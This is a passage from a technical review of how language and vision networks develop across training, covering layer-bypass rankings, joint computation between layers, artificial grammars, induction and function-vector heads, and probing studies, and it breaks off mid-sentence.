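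The other two models were trained to predict labels derived from the middle layer of an already trained model. They learned the different structures more nearly at the same time, and meaning and grammar peaked in lower layers than speech sounds and word forms did. The models shared the same speech data and network size, so whether the order of learning matches the order across layers can depend on what the model learns to predict.

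### Layer rankings last longer than layer effects

Researchers can also rank layers by how much the model needs each one, and check whether that ranking holds throughout training. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) did this with identity bypasses in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*. They skipped each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and counted how often the model's top prediction changed over 4,608 positions in a fixed text.

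They used five checkpoints, at about 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training stage they studied. The five models were Pythia 1.4B, SmolLM2 1.7B (a small open model from Hugging Face) and three sizes of OLMo 2. They tested three models on general text, mathematics and code, and the other two on general text only, making 11 combinations of model and text type.

| Distance between checkpoints | Median Spearman correlation of layer rankings |
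|---|---|
| Next to each other | 0.906 |
| Two apart | 0.831 |
| Three apart | 0.730 |
| First and last | 0.675 |

The ranking therefore persists but drifts. Between the first and last checkpoints, the correlation ranged from 0.380 to 0.785 across the 11 combinations.

The effects changed more than the ranking suggests. The 20% of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5% of the total change. Picking those layers from the same measurements guarantees some concentration, so Tao and colleagues also chose the layers using half of the text and measured their share of the change on the other half. That share was 51–54% in OLMo 2 1B and 77–87% in SmolLM2, compared with 21–23% expected for layers picked at random. In nine of the 11 combinations, the lowest third of the measured layers had the largest share of the change.

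The changes also looked similar on different kinds of text. A pattern built from two kinds of text predicted the changes on the third with a median correlation of 0.944. But each of these five models comes from a single training run, so we don't know whether the same layers would change in another run.

*No Free Swap* covers the start of training, which Tao and colleagues leave out. In Pythia models, it compares the damage from overwriting one layer with a copy of another, which removes the overwritten layer's work, with the damage from swapping the two layers, which changes only their order. In Pythia-1.4B, for pairs up to three layers apart, the difference in damage was close to zero at the start of training (0.026) and at step 1,000 (−0.005), but reached 0.347 by the end. By then, each layer did work that a nearby layer couldn't do in its place, and almost all of this specialisation developed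 after step 1,000.

### Why a bypass effect can grow

Bypassing a layer can do more damage later in training because the layer adds more to the residual stream, or because later layers are more sensitive to removing the same amount. Suppose a layer's contribution has length 2 and each unit removed changes 5% of predictions, so bypassing the layer changes 10% of them. If the contribution grows to length 3 and each unit removed now changes 4% of predictions, bypassing the layer changes 12%, even though later layers have become less sensitive.

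Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in six training runs of Pythia-160M. Between steps 14,000 and 143,000, the average share of predictions changed by a bypass rose from 29.0% to 36.9%. Over the same period, the size of the missing contribution relative to the residual stream, r, rose from 0.39 to 0.59:

r = size(h_(l+1) − h_l) / size(h_(l+1))

To separate the two causes, they removed only part of each layer's contribution, scaled so that the relative size of the loss was the same at both checkpoints:

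r* = γ × min(r_early, r_late)

They set γ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. With full bypasses, this change grew from 0.072 to 0.122. With matched losses, its average over the four values of γ shrank from 0.0290 to 0.0264, with decreases in five of the six runs.

That average combines changes in opposite directions. Over training, the later layers' response grew slightly for the smallest losses (γ = 0.25), didn't clearly change for γ = 0.5, and shrank for the two largest.

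In OLMo 2 7B, by contrast, the relative size of the contributions stayed at 0.39, and the output changed less at the later checkpoint with both full bypasses and matched losses. Tao and colleagues tested whether self-repair could explain why later layers react less, by checking whether those layers damp a missing contribution more than other changes of the same size. In Pythia-160M, the results did not meet the criteria they had set in advance. A growing bypass effect is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the model has come to rely more on a layer, unless researchers also measure how much the layer adds.

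### What layers compute only together

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) isolates the part of a computation that appears only when all the layers in a chosen set run. Bypassing layers one at a time can't show which layers depend on each other in this way.

Take two layers, i and j, with i the lower one, and an input h. Running only layer i gives F_i = h + g_i(h), and running only layer j gives F_j = h + g_j(h). Running both gives:

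F_ij = h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

In the last term, layer j works on an input that layer i has already changed. To isolate the effect of that change, subtract the two single-layer results and add h back once so that it cancels out:

U_ij = F_ij − F_i − F_j + h = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This joint term is the difference between what layer j adds after layer i has run and what it would add without layer i. It is zero if layer i does not change what layer j adds.

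For example, suppose h is 1, layer i always adds 1, and layer j adds the square of its input. Both layers together give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and either layer alone gives 2. The joint term is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3, because layer j adds 4 after layer i but only 1 without it.

With three layers, the same method (called inclusion-exclusion) starts from the result of all three, subtracts the result of each pair, adds back the result of each single layer, and subtracts h. This removes everything that single layers or pairs can explain. For any set of layers T, the formula is:

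U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F_S(h), summed over all subsets S of T

F_S(h) is the result of running only the layers in S, in their usual order, and |T| and |S| are the numbers of layers in T and S. The empty subset gives h itself. A set of six layers has 64 subsets, so the calculation soon takes a lot of compute as the set grows.

Layers may also add longer vectors as training goes on, which would make the joint term grow even if the layers were no more dependent on each other. Kim and Lim therefore divide its length by the length of what the highest layer in the set adds when all the others run:

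Û_T(h) = ‖U_T(h)‖ / (‖g_last(F_rest(h))‖ + ε)

Here "rest" means all the layers in the set except the highest, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example above, the result is 3/4. The result can be greater than 1, so it isn't a share of the layer's output. For example, if a layer adds 2 when the others run but would add −4 without them, the joint term is 6 and the result is 3.

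### Joint computation grows with training

Kim and Lim measured this in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber. The table compares the first and last checkpoints they used, averaged over positions in the network. For Pythia, these are the untrained model and step 64,000.

| Layers in the set | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-1B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.36 |
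| 4 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 0.12 → 0.79 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.03 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.04 → 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

Untrained layers already affect one another a little, but in Pythia-6.9B the joint term shrinks to almost nothing as the set of layers gets larger. After training, it is largest for sets of six. The joint term rose during training for every set size in all seven models (35 combinations). In Pythia-410M, the strongest joint computation became concentrated in a band of early layers just above the bottom of the network.

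In Pythia-1.4B, the measure stayed near its starting level until about 2.1 billion tokens, or step 1,000. Pythia models form induction heads shortly after this point, but Kim and Lim didn't track any particular ability. They note that joint computation could enable new capabilities or result from learning them, and that they can't determine which from their data.

They also tested whether the joint term matters for the model's predictions by subtracting it from the residual stream just after the highest layer in the set and letting the remaining layers run as usual. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Subtracting the joint term raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations, but the margin varied widely. For sets of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint term multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with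 2.0 for the random vector. For sets of four in Amber, the figures were 1.1 and 1.04.

The random vector is a lenient control because a trained model probably makes little use of most directions in the residual stream. Removing an equal-norm piece of the layer's ordinary output would be a stricter test of whether the joint part is special.

The growth may also be an artifact of the formula, which runs layers without the ones below them and so gives them inputs they never received in training. A trained layer may respond strangely to such inputs, which would increase the joint term even if the layers weren't carrying out a computation in several steps.

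Kim and Lim also tested only sets of up to six adjacent layers. If a previous-token head is in layer 3 and the induction head that uses it is in layer 9, no set includes both. The results therefore show that neighbouring layers become more dependent on one another during training, but provide little evidence about dependence between distant layers.

### A stable ranking doesn't show which layers learned first

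A ranking of layers by importance can stay the same whatever order the layers developed in, so Tao and colleagues' correlations do not establish that layers form from the bottom up. The invented figures below give the percentage of predictions that change when each layer is bypassed.

| Share of training completed | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 | 5 |
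| 100% | 40 | 15 | 5 |

Layer 2 is the most important layer at every checkpoint and layer 10 the least, so the rank correlation between any two checkpoints is 1. But layer 10, the top layer, had reached its final effect by the first checkpoint, when layer 2 had only a quarter of its own. To find the order of learning, researchers have to track each layer's effect across checkpoints and see when it approached its final value.

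Even those histories would be incomplete, because Tao and colleagues' first checkpoint comes about 10% of the way through training, which for Pythia is around step 14,000, or 30 billion tokens. By then, Pythia models had already formed induction heads and learned subject–verb agreement. The correlations therefore describe how the ranking shifts after much of the basic organisation is in place, not how the ranking first arose.

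### What one checkpoint can say about another

A profile is a fairly good guide to nearby checkpoints, and sometimes to the model after further training. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared each base model with a version tuned to follow instructions, a version trained on a stronger model's answers, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama were critical for mathematics in nearly all versions. Removing the critical layers cut accuracy by 60–80%. Despite its title, the paper tested no checkpoints from partway through pre-training, so it can't show when these layers became critical.

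The broad role of a layer also seems to settle fairly early. In de Heer Kloots and colleagues' speech models, the layers where each structure peaked emerged between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and hardly moved afterwards. In OLMo 2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson found that moral meaning in context became most readable in layers 8 to 10 and stayed there for the rest of the 36,000 steps. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) studied how a passage's properties relate to the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary. In the open model Apertus, this relationship was strongest in the middle layers at all seven checkpoints.

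The finer details of the profile are less stable. In Pythia-160M, the two layers whose removal mattered least were 5 and 7 at step 14,000 but 8 and 9 at the end of training, even though the layer rankings at the two checkpoints had a correlation of 0.867. Several layers had similar effects, so small changes were enough to alter which two mattered least. *No Free Swap* therefore advises anyone removing layers to test the exact checkpoint they plan to use.

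A profile measured late in training is a weaker guide to how the model developed, because information can become less readable as training continues. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes to recover a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" from "walked", at checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B. In both models, the probes were more accurate at early checkpoints than at the end of training. A probe that fails at a layer of the finished model may therefore have succeeded there earlier in training.

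## When lower layers and earlier training go together

The lower part of a computation should form earlier in training than the higher part when it improves predictions on its own. Training can then strengthen the lower part right away, and the higher part can build on it later. Experiments with artificial grammars show this happening in stages, but also that changing the training data can make the order in training differ from the order across layers. In real language models the two orders match less closely, partly because a component can take on a new function without changing layer.

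### When half a computation already helps

Suppose a computation has a lower part and an upper part. The invented figures below give a model's loss depending on which parts work.

| Parts that work | Lower part helps alone | Upper part helps alone | Parts help only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lower only | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Upper only | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Both | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

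Training adjusts weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. If only the lower part helps on its own, it forms first and brings the loss down to 2.7, and only then does improving the upper part lower the loss further. If only the upper part helps on its own, it forms first, as might happen with the upper head of an induction circuit. If the parts help only together, neither is favored to form first, and learning may be slow because building one part without the other doesn't lower the loss.

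In image recognition, the early layers seem to provide most of the accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) report in *Backward Feature Correction* that a network with two hidden layers can correctly classify more than 75% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. They call this shrinking gain an information gap, and they assume it in their proof that deep networks can learn certain layered functions.

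Researchers can control how much each level of a language helps by inventing the language. The *random hierarchy model* is a family of artificial grammars that generate every sentence as a tree. A root symbol turns into a short group of symbols at the next level, each of those turns into another group, and after a fixed number of levels the symbols at the bottom are the tokens of the sentence. Researchers choose at random which groups each symbol can produce. The network receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the hidden symbols above them.

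Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out why a network should discover these symbols from the bottom of the tree upwards. Two tokens with the same parent are strongly correlated, while two tokens that share only a distant ancestor are weakly correlated. In a small training set, chance variation hides the weak correlations. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation through an ancestor ℓ levels up grows as

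P_ℓ ∝ v m^(2ℓ−1)

where v is the number of symbols at each level and m is the number of groups each symbol can produce. With v = 32 and m = 8, the right-hand side is 256 for parents, 16,384 for grandparents and 1,048,576 for great-grandparents, so each further level takes 64 times as much data. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on larger and larger sets of such sentences, the loss fell in steps close to the predicted sizes.

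These steps come from separate models with different amounts of data, not from one model during training. But if a model sees each example only once, more training also means more data, so the same order should appear during a single run. Results on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles also give the theory some support. As it predicts, the training-set size at which the loss stopped improving depended on how many previous tokens the model could see.

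*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep network can learn such a grammar one layer at a time. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights to every small group of neighbouring tokens. The number of training examples it needs grows roughly as m^L for a grammar with L levels. For shallow networks, the conjectured number is m^(s^L), where s is the size of each group. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, these come to 512 examples for the deep network and about 16.8 million for a shallow one, ignoring constant factors.

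Ren and colleagues also describe in general terms when this approach should work:

- The correct output has to be correlated with the lower-level parts of the computation, so that the lower layers can learn something before the higher ones have learned anything.
- The lower layers must be able to fit this signal without also fitting patterns that belong to higher levels.
- What the lower layers learn has to be in a form that the higher layers can use.

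The correlation in the first condition formalizes the idea that a lower part can help on its own. However, the procedure in the proof trains the layers from the bottom up, so the theorem shows that this order works, but not that a network follows it when all its layers train at once.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found the same order in ordinary transformers, which train all their layers at once. They trained four-layer transformers on 16-token sentences from trees with four levels. They also computed the best possible predictions using only the short-range structure of the grammar, then using progressively longer-range structure as well. As training went on, the transformer's predictions came to match those that used more and more of this structure. In the trained model, successive layers combined tokens over longer and longer distances,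 much as the tree does.

### Fixed trees: one stage of training per layer

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of the two orders. It uses a grammar with eight symbols at each level and three levels of rules. Each symbol turns into either a pair or a triple of symbols at the next level. A quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical (f = 1/4), so each symbol has 2 possible pairs and 16 possible triples.

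Parley trained transformers on two kinds of data from this grammar. With fixed trees, every symbol turns into a triple, so all sentences have 27 tokens and the same tree. With varying trees, each symbol turns into a pair or a triple with equal probability, so sentences have between 8 and 27 tokens, and the model has to infer which of 1,872 possible trees each one has. In both cases, the model learns to predict the last token from all the others and is tested on new sentences from the all-triples tree. There are about 10^16 sentences with that tree, far too many to memorise.

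In both conditions, the loss falls in stages, with flat stretches in between. The height of the first flat stretch follows from counting. On a fixed tree, the last three tokens always form a triple. If the model knows the first two, each of the v = 8 symbols has a one in four chance of completing a grammatical triple, which leaves about vf = 2 candidates. A model that divides its probability evenly between them has a loss of

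ln(vf) = ln 2 = 0.69

compared with ln 8 = 2.08 for a blind guess among all eight symbols.

With varying trees, the last token might complete either a triple or a pair, and the last few tokens don't show which. The pair rules add about two more candidates, so the loss would be ln 4 = 1.39 if the two sets never overlapped. A quarter of the candidates in each set also appear in the other, which makes them more likely and the answer slightly easier to predict. Parley's formula takes this into account:

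ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 0.69 + 0.75 × 0.69 = 1.21

Both formulas are approximations that become more accurate as vf grows, and here vf is only 2. Parley checked the varying-tree formula against sampled grammars and found it already accurate at these settings.

Each further level of the tree rules out more candidates. If N_k is the average number left when the model uses k levels of rules, then on a fixed tree

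N_k = 1 + (v − 1)(m₃ N_(k−1) − 1) / (v³ − 1)

where m₃ = 16 is the number of triples per symbol. Starting from N₁ = 2, this gives about 1.42 candidates with two levels and 1.30 with three, or losses of roughly 0.35 and 0.26. Using the second level therefore lowers the loss by about 0.34, and using the third lowers it by only 0.09. The lower levels help most, and they help without the higher ones.

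To compare training with depth, Parley took one checkpoint from each stage of training and trained linear probes to predict the last token from the residual stream after each layer. In a three-layer transformer trained on fixed trees, the model learned the best possible prediction for each stage during that stage, and this prediction was first readable after the layer with the same number (layer 1 for stage 1, layer 2 for stage 2, and layer 3 for stage 3).

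### Varying trees: the most abstract symbol sits in the middle

Varying trees add a stage to training, because the model first has to learn to tell pairs from triples. The table shows the stages for the varying-tree models, with the approximate losses calculated above.

| Stage | Checkpoint (step) | What the model has worked out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | Which tokens can follow the last two, but not whether the sentence ends in a pair or a triple | 1.21 |
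| 1b | 16,384 | The parent of tokens 22–24, which shows that the sentence ends in a triple | 0.69 |
| 2 | 262,144 | The parent of tokens 19–21 too, so the model can use the last nine tokens together | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | The symbol above tokens 1–9, so the model can use the whole sentence | 0.26 |

Probes for the hidden symbols confirmed this sequence, since each symbol became readable at the stage that requires it. The models still learn local structure first and the most abstract structure last, but the pattern across layers is quite different from that in the fixed-tree model. In transformers with six and twelve layers, the symbol above tokens 1–9, the most abstract of the three, was fully readable by the middle layer. The second half of the network gradually improved the prediction of the last token, which took more layers at stage 3 than at stage 2.

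So at stage 2, the model already needed part of its second half to reach its best prediction. The symbol above tokens 1–9 formed later, at stage 3, but in a lower layer, so the order in which these two computations formed during training is the reverse of their order across the layers.

Part of the older pattern still holds. At the earliest stages of training, almost all of the improvement in the prediction came from the first few layers. The lower layers therefore became useful before the upper ones, but an upper layer did not necessarily hold more abstract information than the layers below it.

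When the trees vary, three neighbouring tokens can look like a grammatical triple by accident. The best algorithm for this problem, called inside-outside, first works up the tree, collecting the possible symbols above each stretch of tokens. It then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out mistaken groupings. A network that does something similar needs layers for the upward pass, then layers for the downward pass, so the top of the tree falls in the middle layers. When the tree is fixed, the groupings are known in advance, so the model has no mistaken ones to rule out.

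The number of layers the models needed fits this account. Three-layer transformers learned the fixed-tree task fully but never reached the final stage with varying trees, even after about ten million steps and with wider layers. Parley conjectures that four layers is the minimum. Using six layers made training better and more stable, and using twelve didn't help further.

Both conditions used the same grammar rules, so the order across layers depends on the data and not just on the architecture or on which rules are simple. But the fixed-tree profile comes from a three-layer model and the varying-tree profiles from models with six and twelve layers, so some of the difference could come from the spare layers. Training a six-layer model on fixed trees would settle this. The results also come from linear probes, and no ablations tested whether the model uses the symbols the probes find. Real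 language has varying and ambiguous sentence structure, so a match of one stage to one layer is the less likely of the two patterns in a real language model.

### Heads that change function in the same layer

In real models, an ability that forms later in training can take over components that first served an earlier one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads summarise the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word.

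To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task and measured how far this restored the right answer:

function-vector score = score of the right answer with the replacement − score without it

A model's induction heads were defined as the top 2% of its heads on the induction measure, and its function-vector heads as the top 2% on the function-vector measure. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. In general, induction heads were in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

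The training order agrees with this, although the evidence covers only the seven Pythia models, at eight checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. With so few checkpoints these dates are rough, but they are far enough apart that the order is fairly reliable.

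The histories of individual heads complicate the match between lower layers and earlier training. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores first developed high induction scores, at about the same time as the ordinary induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Since a head can't move between layers, these function-vector heads are in their layers because induction heads formed there much earlier.

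This may also explain part of the difference in depth. If deeper induction heads are more likely to change function, the remaining ones will on average be in lower layers, even if induction first formed over the same range of layers as function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test this, but it could be tested by comparing the layers of induction heads at step 1,000 and at the end of training.

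Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that models need induction first in order to learn function vectors, with induction serving as a simpler early version that the better mechanism replaces. Accuracy on tasks learned from examples begins to rise when induction heads appear, so induction might well be a partly useful step. But this account doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Their other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided between several functions. That fits poorly with their ablations, in which removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage. The first conjecture could be tested directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form, which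 Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

The ablations also show that the choice of measure can affect the apparent order. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. But for most model sizes, removing induction heads hurt Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which is a difference in loss, more than removing function-vector heads did. Researchers call both measures in-context learning, so a study that used the loss difference to date it in training and few-shot accuracy to locate it in the layers would be comparing two different abilities.

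### Do lower layers settle first?

Instead of following a particular ability, researchers can ask when each layer stops changing. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, did this for two image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded how a layer's neurons responded to a set of images at two points in training, kept the main directions of variation, and lined the two sets up as well as a linear map allows. The similarity of the two sets is the average correlation between the matched directions:

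similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_n) / n

A layer has settled when its similarity to its final state is close to 1. Layers near the input generally settled first, though the very top layers didn't fit the pattern. Raghu and colleagues used this pattern to save computation by freezing layers in order from the bottom. In a ten-layer network, their method would freeze layer 1 after a tenth of the training and layer 2 after two tenths. The method also improved accuracy on new images.

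*Tending Towards Stability* shows a similar pattern in language models. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured what the attention heads and the MLP of each layer add to the residual stream in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They compared each checkpoint c with the last one, C, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

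CKA = ‖A_cᵀ A_C‖² / (‖A_cᵀ A_c‖ ‖A_Cᵀ A_C‖)

A_c and A_C hold the layer's outputs for the same text at the two checkpoints, after subtracting their averages. The double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The result is 1 if the two sets of outputs differ only by a rotation or a change of scale. At every model size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. Larger models also settled faster. A fifth of the way through training, the average score was 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but around 0.5 in the two smallest.

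There is no agreed explanation for this. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* reports that lower layers converge faster and attributes this to the shape of the loss. In this account, the loss changes more gently around good values of the lower layers' weights, so the direction of improvement stays steady from step to step and training progresses faster. If so, the lower layers settle early because they have learned their part.

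The rival explanation is that lower layers settle because the training signal stops reaching them. Training adjusts a layer using information about the error, which passes back from the output through every layer above. If each layer passed on only 80% of the signal, a layer ten levels down would receive 0.8^10, or about 11%. The signal also starts out weaker as the loss falls, so the lower layers might stop changing whether or not they have finished learning. In transformers, the signal can also travel straight back along the residual stream, so it should fade less on the way down. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, note that the two explanations conflict and that it is unclear which is right. The success of freezing is consistent with both, because freezing a layer that no longer receives a signal would also do no harm.

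Measuring when a layer's outputs settle also favours a bottom-up result, because those outputs depend on all the layers below as well as on the layer's own weights. If layer 2 is still changing, the outputs of layer 10 will usually change too, even if layer 10's weights have already reached their final values. Upper layers will therefore tend to look unsettled for longer, whichever layer's weights stop changing first. A fairer test of when a layer was ready would be to take its weights from an earlier checkpoint and put them into the final model, keeping all the other layers at their final weights.

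### Why a settled layer may not have formed anything

Even a perfect measure of when a layer settles wouldn't show when a computation forms, because a layer that never learned anything would have a similarity of 1 to its final state from the first step.

A layer can also stop improving because the layers above it haven't been trained enough. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of an image network called AlexNet for 80 passes through the data. The layer learned some meaningful features, then stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved again.

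They explain this with a small example. Suppose the network has to learn

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The lower layers should learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, which the higher layers can then reuse for the last term. But if the lower layers train alone, they may learn something like (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, because including x₃ approximates part of the last term. Once the higher layers have learned that term, it no longer contributes to the error, and the lower layers can drop x₃. Allen-Zhu and Li call this *backward feature correction*. It happens when Ren and colleagues' condition about clean signals does not hold. The lower layers still start learning first because what they learn is useful on its own, but they reach their final form only with the help of the higher layers.

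A layer's role in the model can also change even when its outputs hardly do. Tao and colleagues found that after the first tenth of training, the effect of bypassing a layer usually changed most in the lowest third of the layers they measured. The results of Diehl Martinez and colleagues would suggest that these layers settle first. The two findings are compatible because the effect of bypassing a layer also depends on how later layers use the information that the bypass removes.

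A model can also perform a computation before the layers involved have settled. Pythia models complete repeated sequences and get subject–verb agreement right within the first few thousand training steps, when most layers of the smaller models are still far from their final state. A curve showing when each layer settles is useful for deciding which layers to freeze, but it doesn't reliably show which ability a model learned first.

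### Linguistic information in BERT over two million steps

Probing each layer for a specific kind of information measures abilities more directly. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed early study of this kind. It covers five training runs, of two million steps each, of BERT, an older type of transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. The public checkpoints started at step 20,000, after most of the learning had happened, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained their own models to cover the earlier steps.

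In probes for nine kinds of information, most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech and the topic of a text reached 90% of their final values by about step 10,000. Scores for grammatical relations between words, and for which expressions refer to the same thing, took until around step 100,000. Scores for the names of people and organisations, sentiment, and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) continued to improve after that.

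To place each kind of information in the network, they let the probe draw on all layers at once and learn a weight α_i for each layer i. The weights add up to one, and the average layer number is the *centre of gravity*:

centre of gravity = Σ α_i · i

A centre of gravity gives only a rough location, because a value of 6 can mean that the information is in layer 6 or that half the weight is on layer 2 and half on layer 10.

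Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centre of gravity for all nine tasks dropped into the lower half of the model. It then rose through the layers until around step 10,000, while the probes were improving fastest. The tasks separated later, continuing until about step 500,000. Topic moved to lower layers, grammar and simpler kinds of meaning settled near the middle, and sentiment and inference moved up.

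In the finished model, the order of tasks across layers fairly closely matches the order in which the model learned them. Topic is in the lower layers and was learned early, grammar is in the middle layers and was mostly learned early, and sentiment and inference are in the higher layers and kept improving late in training. But the tasks took far longer to separate into different layers than most of the information took to appear. At step 10,000, a probe could already recover parts of speech and topic almost as well as at the end of training, yet the tasks still largely shared the same layers.

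The model's encoding of this information also kept changing after the scores levelled off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels using a probe, counting the probe's own complexity. For parts of speech, this number kept falling after step 10,000, which means the information became easier for a probe to extract. The directions the probes relied on still rotated by 5 to 20 degrees between checkpoints at the end of training.

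Newer studies find that the layers settle earlier. However, de Heer Kloots and colleagues studied speech models, and Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo 2 1B may have ended too early to catch a slow separation like the one in BERT. The BERT result is also limited, because it comes from a small model with a different training task. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues caution that larger next-token predictors still need checking. In those they tried, the probes had already levelled off at the earliest available checkpoint.

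## When upper or middle layers learn first

Lower layers can start learning earlier only if their output is useful before the layers above them work. The induction circuit may not meet this condition. Its lower attention head stores information about the preceding token at each position, but this information can't help complete a repeated name until an upper head uses it. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) reports that small transformers learn this circuit from the top down.

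### Artificial text with two kinds of pattern

Bietti and colleagues used sequences of 256 characters with a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow *global bigrams*, pair frequencies taken from Shakespeare that are the same in every sequence. For example, "h" often comes after "t". A few trigger characters are instead always followed by a partner, which is chosen at random for each sequence. The partner of "q" might be "m" in one sequence and "e" in another. The model can learn the global bigrams during training, but it has to find each partner in the preceding text.

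A two-layer transformer predicted partners with at least 95% accuracy after their first appearance, compared with around 55% for a one-layer transformer. To study how the circuit forms, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model to one head per layer and trained only four matrices:

| Matrix | What it has to learn |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward matrix, above both heads | Which character usually follows the current one |
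| Output matrix of the upper head | To raise the logit of whichever character the head attends to |
| Attention matrix of the upper head | To match the current character with positions that hold a trace of it |
| Attention matrix of the lower head | To match each position with the one before it |

They treat each matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors:

W = Σ a_ij v_j u_iᵀ

Here u_i is an input vector, v_j is an output vector, and a_ij is the strength of the link between them. The vectors are random and have 128 dimensions, so any two are nearly at right angles. Multiplying W by u_i therefore returns the outputs linked to u_i, with little interference from other pairs. Researchers can then test an attention or output matrix by itself by counting how often the right output gets the highest score. An attention pattern is less informative because it depends on several matrices at once.

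### The order in the experiments

When all four matrices trained together, the model learned the global bigrams first. The upper head's output matrix also improved quickly, but predictions of partners barely improved. The rest of the circuit took longer, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to slower learning in the attention matrices. The bigrams are at the top of the network partly because the simplified model's only feed-forward matrix sits above both heads.

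To separate the other three matrices, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward matrix and trained only on partners. They froze some matrices for the first 300 steps and trained the rest:

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices without a trained output matrix | No learning |
| Output matrix alone | It learned the right links, but accuracy stayed poor |
| Each attention matrix with the other frozen | The upper one was easier to learn without the lower one than the reverse |
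| Both attention matrices together, after the output matrix | Accuracy became nearly perfect |

The output matrix therefore has to be learned first in this model. The evidence that the upper attention matrix is learned before the lower one is weaker, because it rests on which was easier to learn without the other. Training the two together also seemed to help, possibly because improving one strengthens the training signal for the other.

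### Why the upper parts get a signal first

Training changes a matrix only if a small change to it would lower the loss. The matrix's *gradient* gives the size and direction of that effect, and it depends on what the other matrices already do. Bietti and colleagues worked out the gradients for a simpler case with one trigger, all characters equally likely, and the loss measured only at the trigger's second appearance. They left out the feed-forward matrix, which they expect to learn the bigrams quickly because the current character is a strong clue to the next one.

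**The output matrix.** Before training, the upper head spreads its attention almost evenly, so it passes on an average of all the characters in the sequence. The answer is slightly overrepresented in that average because it must have appeared after the trigger's first occurrence, while other characters are no more common than usual. In a random sequence of 256 characters drawn from a set of 65, each character makes up about 1.5% of the text on average, but the answer's expected share is about 1.9%.

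One training step stores this difference in the output matrix:

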